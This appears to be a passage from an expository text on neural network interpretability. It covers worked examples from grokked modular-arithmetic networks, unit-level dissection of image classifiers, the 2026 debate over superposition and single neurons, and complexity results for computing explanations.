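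The network uses the same rotation method as the sums on a 12-hour clock, but with five clocks at once. For each of the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, it represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. It then combines the two numbers with standard identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v - sin u sin v

and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly the sum, over the five frequencies, of

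cos(2πk(a + b - c)/113)

For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7, because 120 is 113 + 7. The table compares 7 with two wrong answers. It gives all five frequencies equal weight, although the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

| Frequency k | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | -0.37 | -0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | -0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | -0.69 | 0.99 |
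| 52 | 1 | -0.97 | -0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | -1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 15 scores almost as well as 7, but only the correct answer gets the full score at all five frequencies.

A formula of this kind accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five. This is strong evidence that the formula describes what the network does, and not just a pattern that accompanies it. The analysis took what they call "significant amounts of manual effort". The network had been inference-opaque, but experts could now explain its answers in a few lines of trigonometry, even though it still had 226,000 parameters.

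Multiplication took longer to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all the frequencies about equally, but did not attempt a full formula. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a network of the same design as the addition network and found a simple pattern after reordering the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, and ordering the numbers by exponent gives a list that begins 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, so 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 17.

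In this order, only four frequencies stand out, and 496 of the 512 hidden units mainly follow a single frequency. In ordinary numerical order, none do. The network seems to turn multiplication into addition and then add by rotation. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80% of training runs with different random starting weights, but reports no removal tests like those on the addition network, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

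For two years, then, a network of this kind looked irregular to specialists who were examining it in the wrong order. These networks were opaque because no one knew a short description of them, but that was not evidence that none existed. Finding a short description can end this kind of opacity, which is impossible for a network that has none. No comparably short formula is known for a photograph classifier such as ResNet-50. There may be none, or researchers may not have found the right way to examine the network.

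### A network with 432 parameters

The addition network weakens the claim that size is enough to make a network opaque, but it is too large to test Søgaard's bolder hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. A better test comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. The best-studied ones process a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

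The smallest of these has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x1 and x2, so its task is just to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After it reads both numbers, its hidden values are max(0, x2 - x1) and max(0, x1 - x2). x1 is smaller if the first value is above zero, and x2 is smaller if the second is. The trained version has 10 parameters and makes about one error in 13,000, a rate ARC can explain from the parameters.

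ARC also believes it more or less fully understands a network with four hidden units and 32 parameters, which takes three numbers as input. Despite substantial effort, it did not fully understand one with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its units do. One, for example, approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the approximations become less reliable as the units become more complex. ARC designed its own network for the task, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained units to the ones in its design.

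How much this counts against Søgaard depends partly on what an explanation has to achieve. ARC sets a demanding standard, under which an explanation must predict the network's accuracy from its parameters. ARC measures the explanation's length by counting the surprising facts it relies on. Checking whether a number is positive or negative counts as one bit. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of parameters take up 14 bits, comparisons between slopes take up 4, and two pairs of almost exactly equal slopes take up about 22. The total is about 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Going through a deep network's straight pieces one by one would fail, because the pieces multiply with depth and the explanation would soon be longer than the list of parameters.

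A less demanding investigator might accept a rougher account of the 432-parameter network. Volunteers who took up ARC's challenge have described more of its behaviour, though mostly by observing the network rather than deriving its behaviour from the weights. One could also argue that the network is not small, since nobody can keep all 432 parameters in mind.

But a Naive Bayes classifier with two classes and 215 words also has 432 parameters, two for each word and one for each class, and a patient reader could say what each one does. A team of specialists struggled to explain the network of the same size. The network reuses its weights for each of the ten numbers it reads, which makes 160 ReLU operations in all, and the effect of each operation depends on the earlier ones. Søgaard could count those operations as part of the model's size, but "size" would then mean something closer to the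 length of the shortest explanation than to the number of parameters.

### Why training is hard to reconstruct

Training-opacity has different causes from inference-opacity. Søgaard points out that a network could in principle get exactly the same parameters from a lucky random draw as from months of training. Both networks would be equally hard to understand, so how the parameters arose makes no difference to inference-opacity.

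The effect of the order of training examples is easy to see in a perceptron, a yes-or-no unit with a simple training rule. If the unit wrongly outputs 0, the computer adds the input to the weight and 1 to the bias. If it wrongly outputs 1, the computer subtracts them. Suppose the unit has one input, and its weight and bias start at 0. The training inputs 1 and 3 belong to class 1, and -2 belongs to class 0.

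| Order of examples | Final weight | Final bias | z for a new input of -0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, -2 | 1 | 1 | -0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 1, -2 | 3 | 1 | -1.5 + 1 = -0.5 | 0 |

In both cases the first example triggers the only change, and the unit then classifies all three correctly. Yet the two finished units classify -0.5 differently. A Naive Bayes classifier would give the same answer in either case, because it relies on counts, which do not depend on order. Some step-by-step methods also avoid the problem. ID5R, for example, updates a decision tree as examples arrive but always produces the same final tree, whatever their order.

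Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if order matters, because engineers do not normally record the order and millions of examples may have influenced each parameter. The perceptron above has two parameters and depends on order, yet anyone can explain its training. A person who had lost the order could try all six possibilities. Sensitivity to order therefore makes training opaque only if the record is missing or the history is too long to follow. Søgaard attributed the difficulty of following a long sequence of thresholds to its length, and the same reasoning applies to the original ResNet networks, which were trained for up to 600,000 steps.

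The random starting weights also add to the difficulty. They mattered even when Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every step, which left no order to record. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes in the starting weights or training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different methods of modular addition, even with the same training data. Some networks use several methods in parallel.

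Research can make even this part of training less opaque. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with 512 hidden units that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23. Each unit starts with a random mixture of 11 frequencies and ends up with one. They proved, for a simplified version of training, that the unit keeps the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between its incoming and outgoing weights. Someone who had saved the starting weights could use this result to explain why a given unit ended up with its frequency.

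Nanda and colleagues could also trace how the addition network had learned its method, but only because they already knew which five frequencies to look for. The network's accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of training steps and then rose suddenly. By measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies, they found that the method had been forming gradually since about step 1,400. The sudden improvement came after step 9,400, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

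## What do the parts of a trained network do, and do they match human concepts?

Training, rather than an engineer, determined which frequency each hidden unit in the modular-addition networks ended up with. Similarly, in image classifiers, one unit ends up responding to snow and another to trees, although both had the same design. We can call this process functional diversification, in which units that start out alike come to do different jobs through training. To follow a classification, a person has to find out what those jobs are, and may have no words for some of them.

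### How similar units come to differ

A small network for exclusive or, with two hidden units, is enough to show the process. Its output is the sum of the units' results, each multiplied by an output weight. If both units start with the same weights, bias and output weight, the slopes of the loss are the same for both, so every training step changes them equally and they remain copies.

Two copies can do no more than one unit, and one ReLU unit cannot compute exclusive or any more than a yes-or-no unit can.

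Random starting weights solve the problem. Let unit A start with weights of 0.6 for x1 and -0.4 for x2, and unit B with -0.5 and 0.7. Both biases are 0 and both output weights are 0.5. For the input (1, 0), A's z is 0.6 and B's is -0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but it should be 1. If the loss is the squared error, its slope for A's first weight is

2 × (0.3 - 1) × 0.5 × 1 = -0.7

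With a learning rate of 0.1, that weight rises from 0.6 to 0.67. B's weights stay the same, because B's output is 0 and a tiny change in its weights would not alter that. The input (0, 1) strengthens B's response to x2 and leaves A unchanged. For (1, 1), both units are active but the output should be 0, so training lowers all four incoming weights, including the two that are already negative. Repeated many times, these steps make A respond to x1 without x2, and B to x2 without x1.

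The two units take on different jobs because the error is lower when they cover different inputs. The loss doesn't specify either job, and small chance differences at the start of training determine which unit covers which inputs.

### The same outputs from different units

With round numbers for weights, the result of this training would be

h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)

y = h1 + h2

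The earlier network for exclusive or, built by hand, gives the same four outputs. But its first unit counts the inputs that are 1, and its second responds only when both are. Setting h2 to zero in each network exposes the difference:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y without h2 | y without h2 in the earlier network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
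| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two networks therefore give 0 for (1, 1) for different reasons. In the earlier network, both units are active and the output weights make them cancel out, while in this one neither unit is active. Someone who had seen only the four inputs and outputs could not tell which explanation was true, but the two explanations lead to different predictions for other inputs. For (0.5, 0.5), the earlier network gives 1 and this one gives 0.

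### Matching units to labelled concepts

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, automated part of the work of finding out what the units in an image network do. A unit in such a network applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so its outputs form a map of where it responds. They assembled pictures in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the positions where its output was among its highest 0.5%, and compared the marked area with the area of each concept.

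The score is the area the two share divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If a unit marks 100 pixels, dogs cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

They also asked people to judge the units of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Raters saw the image patches that a unit responded to most strongly, along with a short description written by another person. The unit counted as interpretable if the raters accepted the description.

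| Layer of AlexNet | Interpretable units | Share | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | Colours |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | Textures |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | Objects |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | Objects |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | Objects |

The automatic labels were less convincing than descriptions written by people. In the fifth layer, 71% of the raters' votes favoured the automatic labels, compared with 91% for the human descriptions.

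What a unit detects depends on the network's task. For instance, a network that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. What a unit detects also changes during training. Two units of AlexNet first responded to roads, but later one responded to cars and the other to airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition version of AlexNet to recognise scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 256 units in that layer, 139 still responded to the same concept after retraining.

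One of their experiments shows the same thing as the two small networks, but on a larger scale. They replaced the 256 outputs of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of those outputs, chosen so that the next layer could undo the mixing exactly. The network's classifications need not change, but the number of different concepts that matched an individual unit fell by 80%. Training had produced units that match human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures do. But the mixed network would be just as accurate, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network's units will match human concepts.

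### Removing units

A unit may respond to snow even if the network doesn't use that response. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested for this by setting the outputs of chosen units to zero. Their classifier, a version of VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer (the last one that slides weights across the image) matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". That unit alone identified airplanes in a different collection of pictures with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

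The researchers then ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | Which of 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | Not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

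The other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average.

A person who asks why the network calls a photograph a ski resort can therefore get a partial answer in ordinary words, and can test it by removing units. The answer is partial because the four units account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of accuracy lost when all 20 are removed. Bau and colleagues chose the other 16 for their effect on accuracy, not for how well they match a concept. They also found that units important to only one scene, or to none, match concepts less well than units important to many. So a full explanation of why the network chose "ski resort" might have to include units that don't match any concept people can name.

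### Does a matching unit represent a concept?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that networks learn some human concepts but doubts that single units represent them. For Freiesleben, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

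On the first condition, Freiesleben objects that the matches are weak. Even the best examples in the original work on network dissection score only about 0.30, and the threshold for a match is 0.04. If a unit marks as much area as airplanes cover, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the marked area is on airplanes. This is still far above chance, since a unit that marked 0.5% of the pictures at random would score about 0.0025 for a concept of the same size. The method also limits some scores. A unit that marks 0.5% of the area cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5%, even if every marked pixel is on the concept. The label "airplane unit" is therefore informative, but a person who takes it to mean that the unit responds only to airplanes will often be wrong.

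Concepts and units also don't match one to one. In a ResNet, the design with the most detectors, as many as 37 units matched "airplane", but only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit.

For the second condition, Freiesleben cites a 2018 removal study in which accuracy on a class fell by about 8% on average. The losses in the 2020 study were much larger because Bau and colleagues removed 20 units at a time. However, those losses show only that the units matter for recognising ski resorts, not that the snow unit functions as the concept of snow. To establish that, researchers would have to show that removing the unit stops the network from taking snow into account wherever snow is relevant.

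Bau and colleagues came closer with a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area of trees in the pictures fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and walls and windows that the trees had hidden became visible. Freiesleben considers such studies of generators a strong step in the right direction, though their results may not carry over to classifiers.

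Freiesleben also reports experiments in which discouraging units from specialising in particular classes during training sometimes improved accuracy, while encouraging specialisation lowered it. Functional diversification therefore does not have to produce units that each stand for one thing, because a function can be spread across many units.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units respond strongly to things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When this unit is active, a person has to look at other units to tell whether the network is responding to a cat or a car.

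For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the storing of more features than there are units. A layer of four units, for example, can store six features if each feature turns on a different pair:

| Feature | Units turned on |
|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 and 2 |
| Car front | 1 and 3 |
| Flower | 1 and 4 |
| Snow | 2 and 3 |
| Tree | 2 and 4 |
| Ladder | 3 and 4 |

Let u1 to u4 be the outputs of the four units, each 0 or 1. A unit in the next layer can recover "cat face" by computing max(0, u1 + u2 - 1), and other units can recover the remaining five features in the same way. If only a cat face is present, its formula gives 1 and the other five give 0. Each unit is polysemantic because it helps represent three features, but no information is lost. But if a cat face and a ladder appear together, all four units are on and all six formulas give 1, so the network would also register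 a car, a flower, snow and a tree that are not there. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Larger layers have more combinations of units that barely overlap.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. In the mixed version of AlexNet, for example, the mixing made units respond to combinations of things but added no features.

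If superposition is common, inspecting units one at a time means looking at the wrong parts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. The features are often easier to name than the units, but the explanation then depends on how well the second network approximates the first.

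### The 2026 dispute over single units

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned single units by mistake. He had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into units for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later unit recovers the car from that combination. This would be like the example with four units if the formulas in the next layer were missing.

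Cammarata instead suggests that faults in InceptionV1's design made its later layers hard to interpret. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. Cammarata reports that in a version with a better design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. Units in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

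The essay also covers language models, which can be seen as classifiers because they score every item in a fixed vocabulary as the possible next word or piece of a word. Units in these models can have negative as well as positive outputs, and Cammarata counts each unit's two sides separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

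Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. One unit responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most apparent polysemanticity. Someone who saw only the finished unit might find its range arbitrary, so understanding a unit can require a record of how training shaped it.

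Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer a different defence of interpreting single units. Their work, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, covers only language models. They ask what a unit contributes when it is active, whereas earlier researchers mostly asked what makes it active. The contribution is easier to determine because it is always the same list of numbers, multiplied by the unit's current output. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving the units' contributions to other layers.

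One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the score of the word "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, because the two are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since a unit that contributes one concept at a time could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

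They also found that researchers usually have to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although those units generally represent related concepts. So a person may be able to understand what each unit represents without finding a single unit that stores the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected units detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task.

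Other recent work supports the return to units, with limits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from units need no more parts than those built from sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 units were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions to simulate how strongly units would respond. When they removed a unit, its simulated responses repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the unit is most active. This partly meets Freiesleben's second condition, because it tests whether the description captures what the unit does for the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues still call some units genuinely polysemantic.

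Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, where compression is needed more. Having it in the units as well would cause too much interference, the kind that produced the false car and flower above.

The two sides have mostly studied different networks. Freiesleben's evidence comes largely from image classifiers of the 2010s, while most of the favourable evidence from 2026 comes from language models, with Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 as the main exception. For AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that single units explain the network less completely, and less clearly to people, than principal components, the combinations of units along which activity varies most. Both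 results could be right if older designs produce messier units. Understanding a particular classifier therefore still requires checking its own units.

A large network would not be easy to follow even if its units were readable. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of unit outputs to zero in parts of a language model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each word or piece of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Zerilli's terms, such a model might be intelligible part by part but not fathomable as a whole.

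### Structures that do the work of concepts

Suppose that a unit, or a group of units, responds to beds, and that removing it stops the network from recognising bedrooms. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, still advises against saying that the network has the concept of a bed, and prefers the term "functional concept proxy". An internal structure is a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all of those tasks but not in some others. It can be a single unit, a pattern across many units, or something that nobody has yet located.

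According to Boge, concepts can combine and gain new connections. A research parrot named Alex could say whether two unfamiliar objects matched in colour or in shape, which suggests that he had separate concepts of colour and shape and could apply them to new things. Boge argues that deep networks lack such connections, or have senseless ones. In one study of a network that generated pictures of rooms, some units produced greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by removing those units. A person would never learn that smudges belong with beds, so Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between pixel patterns.

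This example is not decisive, because a painter with a shaky hand may spoil a picture of a bed and still know what a bed is. Boge also uses adversarial images, which are stronger evidence. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that people could not see the difference, and their classifier labelled it a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became active in places where there was no such object. "The bed unit was active" is a reasonable explanation of the label "bedroom" for an ordinary photograph. For the altered one, it is still a correct description of the computation, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that something in the picture looked like a bed.

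A unit might likewise respond to irregular borders in photographs like those used in training, but to something else when the clinic changes its camera. A dermatologist who knew the unit only as "irregular border" would have no warning of the change. The name is safe to use only for the kinds of picture on which someone has tested it.

Boge's definition also allows for proxies that match no concept people have. In a mild example from Freiesleben, a network might recognise sweaters by a fine texture that is typical of them but that people don't use. In scientific data, the useful feature may be something nobody can yet recognise or describe, which Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. Researchers could then locate the structure, measure its effect and predict when it will be active, but could explain it to others only by collecting examples. Sometimes people have the concept but haven't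 thought to apply it, as with the exponents that explained the modular-multiplication network.

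## How hard is it to compute an explanation of a classification?

Finding out what a unit responds to takes experiments and human judgement, but other questions about a classification are more exact. A dermatologist might ask how few pixels would have to change for the network to call a mole benign, or which pixels were enough to produce the label "malignant" whatever the rest of the picture showed. The network's parameters determine the answers, so nobody has to interpret individual units to find them, but computing them might take impossibly long. Computational complexity theory studies how much time problems require, and researchers have used it to compare deep networks with simpler classifiers.

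### Four questions about one classification

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed calling one kind of classifier more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer certain questions about it, which they call explainability queries. Their classifiers take inputs that are each 0 or 1 and return one of two classes.

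A classifier that takes a majority vote of three inputs is small enough that we can answer the queries by hand. It returns 1 if at least two inputs are 1, so it returns 1 for (1, 1, 0).

| Query | What it asks | Answer for (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | How few inputs must flip to change the class? | One, since (0, 1, 0) gives 0 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the class, whatever the others are? | The first two inputs |
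| Checking a sufficient reason | Does a particular set of inputs fix the class? | The first and third do not, since (1, 0, 0) gives 0 |
| Counting completions | If some inputs keep their values and the rest vary freely, how many of the resulting cases give 1? | Three of four, if only the first input keeps its value |

The first two inputs are a sufficient reason because (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give 1. No single input is enough. Keeping only the first allows (1, 0, 0), keeping only the second allows (0, 1, 0), and keeping only the third allows (0, 0, 0), all of which give 0. In symbols, a set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for the class of x if

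f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z

Each choice of z is a completion. The count of completions also gives a probability. If the first input is 1 and the two free inputs are independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, the majority classifier returns 1 with probability 3/4.

### Why a computer can't try every case

With three inputs there are only eight cases to check, but each additional input doubles the number. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 784 inputs, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. A computer that tested a trillion images a second for the age of the universe would test fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

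Trying every possible change works when the changes are very small. There are 306,936 ways to flip two of the 784 pixels, so a computer can quickly check whether any of them changes the class. But there are about 2 × 10²² ways to flip ten pixels, which is too many to try.

A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, as it does for many problems. Complexity theorists therefore sort problems into classes by the best that any method could do:

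- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. "Can flipping at most ten pixels change the class?" is in NP, because anyone who has such an altered picture can run the network on it once.
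- coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a proof. "Do these 50 pixels fix the class?" is in coNP, because one picture with the same 50 pixels and a different class proves that they don't.
- Sigma-2 contains problems of the form "Is there something that passes a test against every possible alternative?" Someone who already has the right answer may still face a coNP problem in checking it.
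- #P contains counting problems, which ask how many proofs of "yes" there are instead of whether one exists.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. If P equaled NP, coNP and Sigma-2 would also equal P.

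### Results for three kinds of classifier

Barceló and colleagues applied the four queries to decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge, and each input appears at most once on any path. The multilayer networks use ReLUs, like those described earlier, and end in a unit that outputs yes or no.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
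|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If the complexity classes differ as researchers believe, all four queries are harder for multilayer networks than for decision diagrams, and all but counting are harder for multilayer networks than for perceptrons. The table doesn't rank decision diagrams against perceptrons, because each is easier than the other on one query.

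Explanations are easy to compute for perceptrons because the inputs don't interact. The majority classifier is a perceptron that returns 1 if x1 + x2 + x3 - 2 is at least 0. An input's support for class 1 is its weight if the input is 1 and minus its weight if the input is 0, so the inputs (1, 1, 0) have supports 1, 1 and -1. To find the smallest change that alters the class, we flip inputs from most to least supportive until the class changes, which here takes one flip. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep inputs in the same order until the class stays 1 whatever values the others take. Keeping only the first is not enough, because the others could both be 0, giving 1 + 0 + 0 - 2 = -1. Keeping the first two is enough, because even if the third is 0, the result is 1 + 1 + 0 - 2 = 0. Both procedures are fast even for a perceptron with a million weights, so size, which Søgaard holds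 responsible for opacity, does not by itself make these two queries hard.

In a decision diagram, a computer can find the smallest change by working back from the end points. It gives each end point of the opposite class a count of zero flips and rules out those of the current class. At each question, it adds one flip to the count for the branch that the case doesn't already take, then keeps the branch with the lower count. It repeats this until it reaches the start.

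Checking a sufficient reason in a diagram is also quick. The computer deletes the branches that contradict the fixed inputs and checks whether the end points it can still reach all have the same class. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because there are so many sets to consider. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) point out in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that in a multilayer network there are just as many sets, and each one is also hard to check. The query is whether there is some set of at most k inputs such that every completion has the same class, which is the form of a Sigma-2 problem. A dermatologist who was given the right 50 of 784 pixels could not simply confirm that they are sufficient, because the other 734 pixels still allow about 10²²¹ completions.

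Counting is easier for perceptrons than the table suggests. The hard cases are like counting how many selections of items stay under a knapsack's weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can count quickly if the perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, and can quickly approximate the count closely whatever the weights are. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of multilayer networks.

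### Placing guards with a neural network

The proof that the smallest-change problem is NP-complete for multilayer networks uses a reduction, which turns every instance of vertex cover, a famous hard problem, into a question about a network. An example of vertex cover is deciding whether k guards can watch every corridor in a museum if each guard stands at a junction and watches the corridors that meet there.

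Take four junctions in a row, A to D, with corridors AB, BC and CD. Let the input a be 1 if a guard stands at A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for b, c and d. In a slightly simplified version of the construction, the network has one hidden unit for each corridor:

h1 = max(0, 1 - a - b)

h2 = max(0, 1 - b - c)

h3 = max(0, 1 - c - d)

The network returns 1 if h1 + h2 + h3 is 0, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit is 1 only if its corridor has no guard at either end. With no guards, all three units are 1 and the class is 0. A guard at B turns off h1 and h2 but leaves h3 on, and no other single guard turns off more units. Guards at B and C turn off all three, so the smallest change that flips the class is two inputs, which is also the smallest number of guards that covers every corridor.

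Anyone can write down such a network for any museum. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest change in every multilayer network would therefore give a fast way to place guards in every museum, and so to solve every problem in NP.

### Does depth make explanation harder?

The museum network has only one hidden layer. All the hardness proofs for multilayer networks in the table work with a small, fixed number of layers, so the standard complexity classes cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones.

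Barceló and colleagues turned to parameterized complexity, which treats the size of the answer, k, separately from the size of the problem. Vertex cover can be solved in reasonable time for small k, because the time grows like 2ᵏ multiplied by the size of the museum. For 20 guards, 2ᵏ is only about a million. Finding k people in a crowd who all know one another is also NP-complete, but researchers believe that no comparable method exists.

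There is a hierarchy of problem classes above such problems, with each level at least as hard as the one below. The levels are related to circuits of majority votes with more and more layers. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for a network with 3t + 3 layers, finding the smallest change is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore no harder than level 10 for a six-layer network (t = 1) and at least as hard as level 11 for a 36-layer network (t = 11). If the levels really differ, explaining 36-layer networks is harder than explaining six-layer ones.

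This partly supports the common belief that depth makes networks harder to explain, but the bounds are too loose to show that a 20-layer network is harder to explain than a six-layer one. They also apply only to networks whose weights have few digits. Shallow networks are not easy to explain either. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding a sufficient reason of a given size is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

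### Simple models with hard explanations

The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a decision tree, so an engineer might settle for a minimal one, which would stop being sufficient if it lost any of its inputs. A different set of inputs may give a smaller sufficient reason. A minimal one is easy to find for a tree, because an algorithm can start with all the inputs and discard them one at a time, as long as the rest still determine the class.

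The compromise doesn't work for every model that looks simple. One exception is the decision set, which returns one class if any rule on a list applies and the other class if none does. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show that finding even a minimal sufficient reason for a decision set is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP), although each rule may be short. Many of their proofs use the difficulty of noticing that a model gives every case the same class. For example, the rules "x and y", "not x" and "not y" together cover every case, so the class never changes and no input matters. This is easy to see with three rules but can be very hard with hundreds.

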